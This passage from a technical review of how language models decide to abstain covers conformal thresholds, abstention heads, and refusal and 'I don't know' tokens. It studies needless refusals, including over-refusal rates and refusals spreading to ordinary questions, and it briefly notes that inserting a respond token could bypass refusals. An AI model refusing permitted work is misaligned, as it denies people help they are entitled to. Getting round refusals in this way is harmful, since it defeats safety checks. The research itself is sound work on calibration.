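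Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested the method with Gemini Pro on Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when a person could have gone somewhere, to which the model often gives long answers. They used up to 3,200 questions for calibration. These are the results with all 3,200 and a 10% limit:

| Score | Abstained | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of matches | 11.2% | 6.5% | 7.3% |
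| Expected number of matches | 11.7% | 8.2% | 9.3% |
| Log-probability | 21.9% | 8.4% | 10.8% |

All three scores met the limit, but log-probability required abstaining about twice as often. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows that log-probability would have missed a 10% limit on the answers given. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, it did about as well as agreement. Sampling ten more answers therefore helped with long answers but not with short ones.

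These figures also depend on how the researchers judged whether an answer was right. For the long answers, they used the language model to compare each one with the reference answer, and this method made 4 mistakes in 100 hand-checked cases. They conclude that the true error rate could be up to 5 percentage points higher than the measured rate, so a measured rate of 8% could mean a true rate of 13%.

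### What the average leaves out

The 10% limit is an average over questions, so a system could meet it with 2% errors on history and 30% on medicine if enough users ask about history. Setting a limit for each subject would require calibrating separately on labelled questions from each one.

It is also an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected. A set of 500 questions that happens to contain fewer confident errors than usual produces a threshold that is too lenient. If the true error rate is near 10%, the rate measured on 500 questions typically differs from it by about 1.3 points by chance, so an operator with one calibration set may well exceed the limit by a point or more.

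An operator can ask for a stronger guarantee, under which at least 95% of calibration sets give a threshold that meets the limit. One way, using Hoeffding's inequality, is to subtract a safety margin from the limit:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2n}}$$

For 500 questions, the margin is 5.5 percentage points, which reduces the permitted wrong answers from 49 to 22. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used tighter formulas and found that, with enough calibration questions, the stronger guarantee caused few additional abstentions. It can cause many when the calibration set is small.

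### Methods that bound other quantities

Xu and colleagues object that users can see whether a system answered, so the useful quantity is the chance that an answer it gives is right. Their method starts with a chosen share of questions to answer instead of an error limit. It sets the threshold so that this share of calibration questions passes, and counts how many of the model's right answers also pass. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate a lower bound on the accuracy of the answers given.

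Suppose the model in the worked example gets 300 of the 500 questions right before any abstention. At the 0.7 threshold, the system gives 250 answers, including 201 of the 300 correct ones. The bound is then about 80%, which matches the 80.4% of given answers that were correct. The method gives the accuracy at a chosen rate of answering. If 80% is too low, the operator has to have the system answer fewer questions or find a better confidence score.

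The bound is not a strict guarantee, because its formula treats the model's accuracy on the calibration questions, here 60%, as the exact chance of a right answer to a new question. With 500 questions, that measurement is typically off by about 2 percentage points, which moves the bound by about 3 points. Xu and colleagues tested the bound on one dataset and one model, and the measured accuracy exceeded the bound across a wide range of thresholds.

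They also offer a better score, which measures how strongly the layers that store factual knowledge change the model's internal representation of the text. A small trained model combines these measurements with the token probabilities. The resulting score had an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.86 on the six datasets in the earlier table, higher than any of the three scores there. However, it requires access to the model's internals and hundreds or thousands of labelled answers. Even with this score, only 75% of the answers given were right, averaged over the answering rates they tested.

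Tayebati and colleagues optimise a different quantity, a reward that favours accuracy and penalises abstaining or giving many options. Their system handles multiple-choice questions, with or without images, and can give one option, give a set of options or abstain. Reinforcement learning adjusts the strictness of its two thresholds on the first-token score.

The system targets 90% "coverage", counting a question as covered if the output contains the right option or if the system abstained where it would have guessed wrong. This differs from coverage in the sense of the share of questions answered. The six models in the main comparison averaged between 91.9% and 93.9%. A system could reach such a figure by giving long lists of options or by declining every question it would get wrong, so the figure does not measure how often a single answer is right. The training procedure also computes its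 reward on a test set. If the reported results come from those same questions, they are probably too optimistic, and the usual conformal guarantee no longer applies.

### Declining programming tasks

Code poses a problem for agreement scores because two programs can look entirely different but do the same thing. *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces CodeRefuser, which compares programs by running them. For each task, the model writes 64 programs and 64 test cases. The system groups programs that produce identical outputs on the tests, then computes either the share of programs in each group or the semantic entropy of the groups. It declines the task if no group is large enough or the entropy is too high.

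The model's own tests can be faulty. For example, a test of programs that compute the $n$-th Fibonacci number might use a negative $n$. One program might then raise an error, another return zero and a third never finish, so their results differ even though all three are correct. CodeRefuser therefore discards tests on which many programs crash or the outputs vary widely.

Zhou and colleagues set the threshold using tasks that have reliable tests. For each task, they estimate the chance that three random programs would all be wrong. If 20 of 64 programs are correct, for example, this chance is about 32%. The procedure limits the average of this chance over all tasks, counting declined tasks as zero. With the default settings, the limit is 20% and holds for at least 90% of calibration sets. Because the average includes declined tasks, the failure rate on the tasks that the system attempts can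 be higher.

Zhou and colleagues also state the guarantee in a stronger form, as if it limited the risk of each task with 90% confidence. A limit on the average risk does not imply this. If half the tasks had no risk and the other half had a 40% risk, the average would be within the 20% limit, but half the tasks would exceed it. In their experiments, over 90% of tasks did stay below the limit, but the proof does not guarantee this.

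Running the code avoided many needless refusals. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, a perplexity threshold had to decline over 80% of tasks to meet the 20% limit with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, while CodeRefuser had to decline only 30%. Even with 256 programs per task, the perplexity method was less accurate at choosing which tasks to decline, so CodeRefuser's advantage does not come just from more sampling. However, 64 programs and 64 tests require a lot of computation for a single request.

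### When the deployed questions differ

Conformal guarantees require the calibration questions and the deployed questions to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This condition fails if users start asking about new subjects or writing in another style. Suppose the system in the worked example begins to receive questions about obscure people, on which the model is confident but often mistaken. It might answer 60% of questions and get 30% of those wrong, so that 18% of all questions receive wrong answers. The operator could not detect this from the calculation. A harder mix of questions adds fewer errors if confidence falls along with accuracy, because the system abstains more.

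Calibration can be much worse on unfamiliar questions. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) samples several answers, takes the most common one and averages the confidence that the model states for it. This score's calibration error was 17.62 points on questions like those used to develop the paper's training method and 30.53 points on other questions. Training the model to state its confidence better reduced these errors to 9.67 and 18.19 points.

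Zhou and colleagues tested CodeRefuser on a changed set of questions by calibrating it on MBPP and applying it to HumanEval, another set of Python problems. The table shows the share of declined tasks that the model was likely to fail, using the version of CodeRefuser that uses group sizes.

| Model | Calibrated on HumanEval | Calibrated on MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 72.0% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 73.3% | 40.6% |
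| CodeLlama | 91.7% | 91.5% |
| WizardCoder | 61.4% | 72.1% |

Zhou and colleagues report no significant decline, which is a fair description of three of the models. For Qwen2.5-Coder, however, the share of refusals that were mistaken rose from about 27% to 59%. They also report that the risk on admitted tasks stayed under control after the change. If so, the mismatch harmed users whose solvable tasks were refused, which the error limit does not prevent. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so some of the variation between models may be chance, and both datasets consist of short Python exercises. A different programming language or a large codebase would be a harder test.

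Changing the model can also invalidate a threshold. Zhang and colleagues found that training a model for accuracy often weakened its own confidence signals, although a separate confidence estimator mostly recovered once they refitted it to the new model. An operator who updates the model, prompt or temperature therefore needs to recalibrate. The operator also has to keep labelling a sample of live questions to notice when users have changed.

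## Adding an abstention head

An operator with access to a model's activations can train a separate module, called an abstention head, to supply the confidence score. The head reads the model's activations or outputs and estimates whether the model should answer. The operator then sets a threshold on the estimate, as with any other score.

### Predicting whether the model knows

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version, an extra output called a value head, added to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The head reads the last token of a question and predicts P(IK), for "I know", the probability that the model will answer correctly. If a model gets 21 of 30 sampled answers to a question right, for example, the training target is 70%. Unlike P(True), which rates a particular answer, P(IK) needs only the question,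 so a system can abstain before generating an answer.

A head trained only on trivia could partly predict which mathematics, programming and story-completion questions the model would answer correctly. But its probabilities were poorly calibrated on those tasks, so a threshold set on trivia would not have corresponded to the same chance of a correct answer. The head's estimate also rose when the prompt included a document relevant to a trivia question or a useful hint for a mathematics problem, although its training had included neither.

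Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that the head might learn how hard a question is in general rather than whether this particular model knows the answer. They compared two similarly capable models trained on different data. Each model was somewhat better at predicting its own knowledge than the other's, but swapping the training labels between them made only a small difference. General difficulty may therefore account for much of what the head learns.

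Later abstention heads use more specific signals, such as the parts of the model that make it more likely to answer, the tokens of a finished answer, or a chain of reasoning as the model writes it.

### The commit–abstain margin

A model that can abstain already makes a choice when it picks the first token of its reply. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measure how strongly it leans one way:

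$$\Delta = \max_{t \in C} z_t - \max_{t \in A} z_t$$

where $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$, $A$ is a set of 17 tokens that open an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Cannot" and "Unclear", and $C$ is the rest of the vocabulary. They call $\Delta$ the commit–abstain margin. If the best answering token has a logit of 14.2 and the best abstaining token has 12.9, the margin is 1.3, and the answering token is $e^{1.3}$, or about 3.7, times as probable.

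Under greedy decoding, setting the margin threshold at zero reproduces the model's default behavior. The sign of the margin matched the full reply in 97.6% of cases, and most of the exceptions were replies that started like answers but ended as abstentions. The set $A$ includes "I", which can begin "I think" as well as "I don't know", but the high agreement suggests that this ambiguity rarely caused mismatches.

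Nguyen and colleagues tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three datasets, each half answerable and half not. KUQ contains questions with no definitive answer, such as unsolved research problems. SQuAD 2.0 questions are about a passage that may not contain the answer. MuSiQue questions require several documents, one of which is missing when the question is unanswerable.

Answerable questions tended to have larger margins, with an average AUROC of 0.811. The margin separated the two kinds of question best for Qwen 9B on MuSiQue, with an AUROC of 0.913, and worst for Llama 3B on SQuAD 2.0, with 0.640. Yet on average the margin favoured answering on 27% of unanswerable questions and abstaining on 29% of answerable ones. The models therefore had useful information that their decisions did not fully reflect, much as Du and Hu found for impossible questions and others have found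 in vision-language models.

### Tracing the margin to its sources

These models are transformers, which build their hidden state by adding up the outputs of many components. Among these, attention heads move information between tokens, and MLP sublayers process each token separately. The margin is approximately a sum of the components' contributions, each of which pushes towards answering or abstaining.

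To find the components that matter, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each promising candidate:

1. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. They continued the training with added pressure to open every gate, and noted which gates stayed closed.
3. They went back to the result of the first step, added pressure to close every gate, and noted which stayed open.

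The components whose gates resisted are called the commit–abstain circuit, and they make up 5.2% of all components in the median model. Those that promote answering tend to act in earlier layers, and those that promote abstaining act later, often too weakly to reverse the decision to answer.

Multiplying the later components' output by up to three reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised false abstention from 32.0% to 41.5%, so strengthening these components alone does not solve the problem.

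The names of the two groups are also imprecise. The procedure can class a component as abstention-promoting even if it pushes towards answering on every question, as long as it pushes harder on the unanswerable ones. Removing the commitment-promoting components made the models answer more often, not less. The circuit is therefore better evidence of where the decision to answer or abstain forms than of what each component does.

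### What the head adds

The head built on this circuit is a small neural network. It takes as input the individual contributions of 16 to 64 components, along with summary statistics such as their mean and sum, and outputs the probability that the question is answerable. The threshold is chosen using a validation set.

Reading the contributions separately can reveal conflicts between them that the total doesn't show. In one case, Llama 3B was asked whether simple tools and data sharing could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis, an open research problem. The margin was +7.9 and the model answered yes. A single component contributed +8.3, while many of the others pushed towards abstaining. The head estimated an 8.9% probability that the question was answerable, so the system would have abstained.

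On the test questions, the head made the right decision 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the margin cut at zero, a gain of 12.2 percentage points. False abstention fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. Logistic regression on the same inputs gained 10.6 points, so most of the improvement does not require a neural network. The choice of components matters more, since a network reading the same number of randomly chosen components from outside the circuit averaged 69.4%, about the same as the margin.

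Results differ widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. The table compares the margin thresholded at zero with the head. The last column can be calculated from the other two because half of the questions are answerable.

| Dataset | Right decisions | Answerable questions declined | Unanswerable questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 70.7% → 92.3% | 24% → 7% | 35% → 8% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 66.5% → 74.5% | 25% → 12% | 42% → 39% |
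| MuSiQue | 70.4% → 77.4% | 47% → 19% | 12% → 26% |

Most of the gain in accuracy comes from KUQ. On MuSiQue, models with the head answer more than twice as many unanswerable questions as the unmodified models do. Across the three datasets, the share of unanswerable questions that the models answer falls only from 29.6% to about 24.5%, so the head mainly prevents needless abstentions. An operator who cares most about avoiding unsupported answers would need a stricter threshold, which would bring back some of those abstentions.

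The comparison also favours the head because its threshold is tuned, while the margin's stays at zero. Nguyen and colleagues do not report the margin's accuracy with a tuned cutoff, which could be much higher for some models. On MuSiQue, Llama 8B abstained on 98% of unanswerable questions but also on 74% of answerable ones, for an accuracy of 62%. Its AUROC was 0.875, so a lower cutoff would have let it answer many more answerable questions and few more unanswerable ones. If the margins for the two kinds of question are normally distributed with equal variance, the best cutoff would give about 79% accuracy, the same as the head.

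Zero was already a reasonable cutoff for most of the other model-dataset pairs. The same rough calculation across all 30 gives an average gain of about 2 points from tuning the cutoff, so the fixed cutoff probably explains only a small part of the 12.2 points. The head also has a higher AUROC on the test questions (0.864 against 0.782), a measure that does not depend on a cutoff.

A bigger gap in the evidence is that Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions. A decision to answer counts as right whenever the question is answerable, even if the model's answer would be wrong. Their head would let through about 19 more of every 100 answerable questions. The model may have declined some of those because it did not know the answer, and the number of extra wrong answers is unknown.

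Without retraining, the head also beat a zero threshold on the margin on two new datasets, HotpotQA and SelfAware, for all 12 models tested, including two with 27 and 35 billion parameters. The average gain was 6.9 points, a little over half the gain on the original datasets.

### Finding the tokens that reveal an error

*Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (Niu, Haddadi and Pang, 2025) introduces HaMI, a detector for the wrong answers that the circuit study did not cover. HaMI reads the hidden states of an answer the model has already written. Earlier detectors usually read a fixed position, such as the last token, but the mistake may be in a name or date anywhere in the sentence.

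HaMI's training labels mark only whole answers as right or wrong, so it has to learn which tokens are part of an error. A small network scores each token by how likely it is to be part of one. HaMI then averages the highest scores from about a tenth of the tokens, or three tokens in a 25-token answer. Training raises this average for wrong answers and lowers it for right ones. The highest-scoring tokens in a right answer look most like errors, so the network learns from its most likely false alarms. A second training term keeps the scores of neighbouring tokens similar.

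The full version also scales the hidden states by a measure of agreement among several sampled answers. Its AUROC ranged from 0.774 to 0.903 across three models and four sets of factual questions. The table shows the effect of each idea separately on two of the question sets. The first two columns of figures use the agreement measure.

| Model and dataset | Last token only | Selected tokens | Selected tokens, without agreement |
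|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, TriviaQA | 0.890 | 0.897 | 0.854 |
| Llama 8B, SQuAD | 0.804 | 0.826 | 0.783 |
| Mistral 12B, TriviaQA | 0.873 | 0.903 | 0.883 |
| Mistral 12B, SQuAD | 0.825 | 0.837 | 0.813 |

In HaMI, selecting tokens adds between 0.007 and 0.030 to the score, while agreement, which requires extra sampling, adds between 0.020 and 0.043. Agreement therefore helps more than the token selection that distinguishes HaMI from earlier detectors. The answers averaged only 10 to 17.5 tokens, and selection might matter more in long ones.

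Nguyen and colleagues trained HaMI on their own data and compared it with the circuit head. HaMI averaged 79.2% accuracy against the head's 81.4%, and the head did better in 20 of 30 combinations of model and dataset. HaMI was sometimes clearly better, as with Qwen 9B on KUQ, where it reached 97.6% against 90.4%. Semantic entropy was close to chance, with an average AUROC of 0.53. A practical advantage of the circuit head is that it can be used before the model writes anything, whereas HaMI requires at least one generated answer.

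### Abstaining partway through reasoning

Models that reason step by step may write thousands of tokens before they reach a wrong answer, so *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) checks at every token whether to abstain. Checking only the question would avoid generating any of those tokens, but the check would have no information about which line of reasoning the model will take. Waiting for the finished answer provides more information but saves no computation.

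They add a stop action to the model's choices. A right final answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and stopping earns a fixed reward $r$ between the two, which stands for the value of passing the question to a person or a stronger model. The expected reward from continuing is then the probability of a right final answer, given the question and the text so far:

$$V_t = P(\text{final answer is right} \mid \text{question, first } t \text{ tokens})$$

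The system stops as soon as $V_t$ falls below $r$. With $r = 0.4$, it would continue as the estimate fell from 0.7 to 0.55 and stop when it reached 0.35.

If the system knew $V_t$ exactly, this rule could never earn less on average than always answering, because it only replaces continuations worth less than $r$ with $r$. The rule can still stop too early. Suppose an approach has a 50% chance of working, and the next step will show whether it does. The chance of a right answer is 70% if the approach works and zero if it doesn't. The current value is 0.35, so with $r = 0.4$ the rule stops and earns 0.4. Deciding after the next step would earn 0.7 half the time and 0.4 the other half, an average of 0.55. Davidov and colleagues prove that the rule is optimal only for a model whose reasoning already earns the highest possible reward.

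A two-layer network estimates $V_t$ from the model's final hidden state at each token. To create the training data, the model generates complete solutions, and every token in a solution is labeled by whether the final answer is correct.

Davidov and colleagues tested the method with Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on school problems from GSM8K and competition problems from OlympiadBench. The table shows the share of OlympiadBench answers that were correct when each system abstained on 90% of problems. The middle column gives results for the best method that checks only once, either before the model starts generating or after 100 tokens.

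| Model | Always answers | Best single check | Check at every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 75% | 91% |

Reaching such high accuracy means withholding many right answers. Out of every 100 problems, Phi-3-mini originally solved 16, and the system that checks at every token delivers 6.4 of those solutions. For Qwen, it delivers 9.1 out of 43. On GSM8K, where the models solve 87% to 88% of problems, abstaining on 10% raises the accuracy of the remaining answers to 92%. About half of those abstentions withhold a right answer, so they are worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least roughly as much harm as a right one does good.

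Checking at every token uses more computation than rejecting problems at the start, since the model has to write something first. At 10% abstention, the method saved 63% to 86% as many tokens as a check before the start would have, and at 90% it saved 92% to 95% as many. On average, it stopped in the first half of the solution.

The estimator also transferred between the two datasets. One trained on GSM8K did almost as well on OlympiadBench as one trained on OlympiadBench, and transfer in the other direction lost slightly more performance. This result is stronger than the early value head's partial transfer, although both datasets consist of mathematics problems.

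The stopping rule can serve other purposes if the reward changes. One test used prompts that tend to elicit toxic text and rewarded non-toxic replies. The rule eliminated toxic replies by abstaining on 30% of prompts, while the best alternative had to abstain on 60% to do the same. The test used only the mathematics model, so it provides little evidence of how well the rule would protect a general chatbot.

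An operator can set the threshold to reach a chosen abstention rate or set it equal to $r$. The first method requires only that the estimates rank solutions correctly, and the actual rate came within 1.2 percentage points of the target on average. The second also requires calibrated estimates, and Davidov and colleagues had to correct theirs before comparing the results with the theory.

### Access, labels and retraining

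All of these heads read hidden states or the outputs of internal components. The company that runs a model can add one, as can anyone who runs an open-weight model, but a customer who receives only text through a commercial interface cannot.

The labels determine what the head learns to detect. The circuit head needs questions labeled answerable or unanswerable. HaMI used about 2,000 answers per dataset that GPT-4.1 had judged right or wrong, so the detector can learn GPT-4.1's mistakes. The stopping rule is easiest to train where a program can check the final answer, as in mathematics.

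The training itself is quick. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), which re-examines HaMI, reports training times of about 140 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 220 seconds for a 70-billion-parameter one on a single GPU, excluding the time to generate and label answers. Nguyen and colleagues took an estimated 13 minutes to measure the margin, locate the circuit and train its head for the quickest model, and about two hours for the slowest.

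The operator has to repeat this work when the model changes. The circuit occupies different components in each model, and Davidov and colleagues train a separate estimator for each model without testing whether it still works after an update. Fine-tuning can change the hidden states that a head takes as input. It can also change which questions the model gets right. The old correctness labels are then out of date, and the operator needs new answers from the updated model before retraining the head.

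## Training special tokens for refusal and uncertainty

A developer who can fine-tune a model can train it to emit a special token when it should abstain, instead of adding a separate module to make that decision. The operator can then set a threshold on the token's probability.

### Refusal tokens

Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, put a refusal token before every refusal in the training data and a respond token before every other reply. After fine-tuning, the model predicts one of the two before it writes anything else, and that token steers the rest of the reply. The operator can leave the choice to ordinary decoding or choose a threshold $T$ and emit the refusal token whenever

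$$P(\text{refusal token} \mid \text{request}) > T$$

Lowering this threshold produces more refusals, unlike lowering a confidence threshold. In one of the paper's examples, the question is when George Orwell wrote "The Invisible Man". The model replies that H. G. Wells wrote it when the threshold is low, but says that Orwell wrote it in 1952 when the threshold is high.

Most of the tests use CoCoNot, a dataset with five categories of requests that a model should turn down: incomplete requests, unsafe requests, "indeterminate" requests that have no settled answer, "unsupported" requests for something the model cannot do, and "humanizing" requests that treat the model as a person. CoCoNot also includes contrast examples, which resemble these requests but which the model should answer.

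Jain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on UltraChat, a general set of conversations, and added about 10,000 refusals and 1,000 contrast examples from CoCoNot. The test has 1,000 requests to refuse and 379 contrast requests to answer. No thresholds were in use for these results:

| Added to UltraChat | Token | F1 | Contrast requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 0.644 | 1.3% |
| Refusals | None | 0.900 | 31.8% |
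| Refusals | One refusal token | 0.914 | 32.9% |
| Refusals and contrast examples | None | 0.918 | 18.2% |
| Refusals and contrast examples | One refusal token | 0.940 | 13.3% |
| Refusals and contrast examples | Five category tokens | 0.935 | 11.6% |

The contrast examples prevented more needless refusals than the token did. They reduced the share of contrast requests refused from 31.8% to 18.2%. Adding the token reduced it further to 13.3%, or about 19 fewer refusals. Without contrast examples, the token did not reduce the share. F1 is a poor measure of usefulness here because refusing every request would score 0.841.

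The token's benefit also varies between models. It reduced needless refusals from 19.1% to 11.4% on Llama-3.1 8B but raised them from 12.1% to 14.5% on Mistral v0.3, where F1 hardly changed. Jain and colleagues suspect the benefit depends on the model and the training settings. Adding the token did not harm Llama-3's general abilities, as its average score on other benchmarks was 62.0% with the token and 61.6% without.

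### Refusals that spread to other questions

Teaching a model to refuse one type of question can make it refuse others. Jain and colleagues studied this with temporal questions, which concern events after the model's training data ends or depend on today's date. An example is a question about last month's unemployment rate in Australia. They used Llama-3 70B to generate about 2,000 such questions from news articles, with a refusal for each, and added these pairs to Alpaca, an instruction dataset with hardly any refusals.

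After training on this mixture, the model refused about 15% of questions from TriviaQA, a set of ordinary trivia questions, up from almost none. As few as 200 temporal refusals raised the refusal rate somewhat. The refusal token limited the increase when the training data contained few refusals, but helped less as their number grew.

Adding one contrast example for each refusal prevented the increase. These examples asked about dated events between 1990 and 2020, so a date in the question no longer reliably indicated that the model should refuse. But they also prevented some useful spillover to CoCoNot's other categories, where refusing is correct. Without the contrast examples, refusals in those categories rose from about 40% to about 50%.

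The experiment measured whether the model answered, not whether its answers were right. The researchers generated answers to the contrast questions with Llama-3 70B, which they told to make up information if necessary so that it would not summarise copyrighted articles. Training on such answers could teach a model to invent facts about past events. Using verified answers instead would avoid that risk.

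The refusal rate also depends on the stage of training. Adding temporal refusals to supervised fine-tuning raised the share of temporal questions the model refused from 12.1% to 66.8%. Adding them instead to preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies, produced a rate of only 21.6%.

### A separate token for each reason

With a single refusal token, changing the threshold affects refusals of every kind. The version with five category tokens lets an operator adjust each kind separately. The system finds the most probable of the five refusal tokens and emits it if the operator has selected its category and its probability exceeds the threshold. Otherwise, the system emits the most probable token overall. Suppose the respond token has a probability of 80%, the humanizing token 12% and the other four refusal tokens 2% each. A threshold of 10% on the humanizing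 token would produce a refusal, even though the respond token is far more probable.

Jain and colleagues applied a threshold of 0.1 to the humanizing and indeterminate tokens because models tended to refuse too few requests in those categories. They compared this with a threshold of 0.1 on the single refusal token.

| Setting | F1 | Humanizing refused | Indeterminate refused | Contrast refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
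| Category tokens, no threshold | 0.935 | 85.2% | 85.6% | 11.6% |
| Category tokens, threshold on two | 0.946 | 90.1% | 93.6% | 11.9% |
| Single token, threshold | 0.938 | 93.8% | 88.5% | 22.8% |

The category thresholds increased correct refusals with almost no increase in needless ones, whereas the threshold on the single token raised needless refusals from 13.3% to 22.8%.

This comparison probably overstates the advantage of category tokens. The researchers chose a threshold of 0.1 for them because it gave the best F1 on the test questions, and used the same value for the single token, where it lowered F1. A higher threshold might have suited the single token better. F1 can also reach 0.946 without selecting categories, by adding the probabilities of all five tokens and refusing when the total exceeds 0.6.

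Category tokens are more useful when an operator wants to change one kind of refusal without changing the others. Blocking one token mostly reduced refusals in its own category. The exception was the humanizing token, because many humanizing requests also fit other categories. For example, if someone asks for stock tips, the model may still refuse with that token blocked, because it lacks current prices or because financial advice could be unsafe.

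An operator can get a similar effect by adding a constant, called a logit bias, to a token's logit. Adding 4 multiplies the token's odds by $e^4$, or about 55. Doing this for the same two tokens gave an F1 of 0.943.

### How closely the reply follows the token

A refusal token makes a refusal likely but does not guarantee one. With the single-token model, 1,019 of the replies that began with a refusal token were refusals and 29 were answers. Among replies that began with a respond token, 277 were answers and 46 were refusals. Overall, the reply did not match the token in 5.5% of cases. Many of the 29 answers gave a disclaimer before answering, for example by saying that the model has no personal opinion on climate change and then describing the scientific consensus. Llama-3.1 70B classified the replies, and its labels matched human labels on only about 91% of a sample, so some of the mismatches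 may be labeling errors.

As a stronger test, Jain and colleagues blocked the token entirely on XSTest, which contains 250 safe prompts that can look dangerous and 200 unsafe ones. With the token available, the model refused 16.4% of the safe prompts and 90.5% of the unsafe ones. With the token blocked, it refused 5.6% of the safe prompts and 63.5% of the unsafe ones. Most refusals of unsafe prompts therefore did not depend on the token, so an operator could not switch them all off by blocking it. Blocking it to avoid needless refusals would also be risky, since the model refused 27 fewer of every 100 unsafe prompts.

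The token's probability is also poorly calibrated. The expected calibration error was 12 percentage points between the probability and how often the model emitted the token, and 27 points between predicted refusal rates and how often the replies were refusals. A temperature of 2 reduced these errors to 11 and 23 points. Neither error measures how often refusing was the right decision, so an operator still needs labelled requests to set the threshold.

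Refusal tokens make a model's decisions more consistent. When a model with the tokens replied to each CoCoNot question five times, it made the same choice between answering and refusing on 87% of questions, compared with 81% for a model without them. However, a user who could insert the respond token into the conversation might bypass a refusal, so Jain and colleagues argue that commercial interfaces should not let users enter it.

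### Learning an "I don't know" token from ordinary text

Refusal tokens require training data that separates refusals from answers. *I Don't Know* (Cohen, Dobler et al., 2024) introduces IDK-tuning, which instead trains an IDK ("I don't know") token by continuing the model's pretraining on ordinary text.

Normally, the training target puts 100% of the probability on the token that actually comes next. When the model's most probable token is a different one, IDK-tuning moves a share $\lambda$ of the target to the IDK token:

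$$\lambda = \Pi\left(1 - \frac{p_{\text{gold}}}{p_{\max}}\right)$$

Here $p_{\text{gold}}$ is the probability that the model gives the correct token, $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability it gives any token, and $\Pi$ is a cap, which Cohen and colleagues set to one half. Suppose the text is "Paris is the capital of" and the model gives "Germany" a probability of 40% and "France" 10%. Then $\lambda$ is 0.5 × (1 − 0.1/0.4) = 0.375, so the new target is 62.5% "France" and 37.5% IDK. The loss is

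$$-(1-\lambda)\log p_{\text{gold}} - \lambda \log p_{\text{IDK}}$$

Raising either probability reduces the loss. The cap leaves at least half of the target on the correct token, so the model keeps learning the facts in the text.

If the correct token is the most probable, $\lambda$ is zero and the loss is the ordinary loss plus a penalty of $-\log(1-p_{\text{IDK}})$ for any probability on the IDK token. Replacing the ordinary loss without the cap or the penalty made the model put most of its probability on IDK every time.

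$\lambda$ depends on how far the correct token's probability is below the top token's, so it also rises when the model is confidently wrong. If the model gives "Germany" 90% and the correct token, "France", 1%, $\lambda$ rises to 0.494. This could help with mistakes that a model makes every time, which scores based on agreement tend to miss. But ordinary text contains many words that nobody could predict, such as the next adjective in a description, and the loss treats these as gaps in knowledge too. Cohen and colleagues suggest applying it only to tokens likely to express facts, such as names.

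### Results on factual questions

Cohen and colleagues tuned Mistral-7B on about a billion tokens and tested it on questions that GPT-4 had rephrased as sentences to complete. They define precision as the share of the model's answers that are correct, and recall as the share of all questions it answers correctly. On PopQA, precision rose from 35.5% to 78.1%, but recall fell from 35.5% to 20.5% and F1 fell from 35.5% to 32.5%. On TriviaQA, precision rose from 52.0% to 72.5% and recall stayed at 52.0%.

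The F1 score makes the PopQA result look like a loss, but it gives little weight to the errors that the model avoided. Precision and recall together imply how many right and wrong answers each system gave per 100 questions:

| System | PopQA right | PopQA wrong | TriviaQA right | TriviaQA wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 35.5 | 64.5 | 52.0 | 48.0 |
| First-token threshold | 20.6 | 11.3 | 41.1 | 17.3 |
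| P(True) | 29.0 | 43.0 | 47.5 | 33.3 |
| Semantic entropy | 20.4 | 9.3 | 52.5 | 24.1 |
| IDK token | 20.5 | 5.7 | 52.0 | 19.7 |

On PopQA, the IDK token lost 15 right answers and prevented about 59 wrong ones. That trade is worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a quarter of the credit for a right one.

Cohen and colleagues did not use the matched-coverage comparison that Zhang and colleagues recommend. But on PopQA, three of the systems gave almost the same number of right answers, and the IDK token gave the fewest wrong ones. On TriviaQA, it also gave fewer wrong answers than semantic entropy, with nearly the same number of right ones. However, the semantic-entropy system answered whenever more than half of its samples had the same meaning. This threshold was not tuned, so a better one might narrow the gap.

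The gains don't come from facts the model learned during the extra training. When Cohen and colleagues trained Mistral on the same text with the ordinary loss, it answered 35.2% of PopQA and 52.2% of TriviaQA correctly, about the same as before. They examined 200 of the tuned model's remaining errors by hand. In 68.5%, the model gave the same wrong answer as before tuning, and in 9% it had previously been right. Another 16% were abstentions in words such as "unknown", which the automatic grading had counted as errors.

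The token is less suited to long replies. In tests on summarization, Cohen and colleagues ignored it because the model was likely to produce it somewhere in a long text. Summary quality fell by 0.1 to 0.3 points on a 100-point measure of overlap with reference summaries, which suggests that IDK-tuning does little damage to summaries. However, the tuning doesn't give the model a way to abstain within a summary.

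IDK-tuning failed on the two smallest models tested, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M. Their initial probability for the new token was so small that the computer rounded it to zero, which made the loss extremely large and caused extreme changes to the models' weights. Their predictions became almost uniform across the vocabulary. At the worst point, none of Pythia-160M's predictions were correct, and neither model fully recovered. Pythia-410M avoided the problem, although its initial probability for the token was below 5 in a billion. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a better starting value for the token might prevent the failure.

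### Tests on newer models

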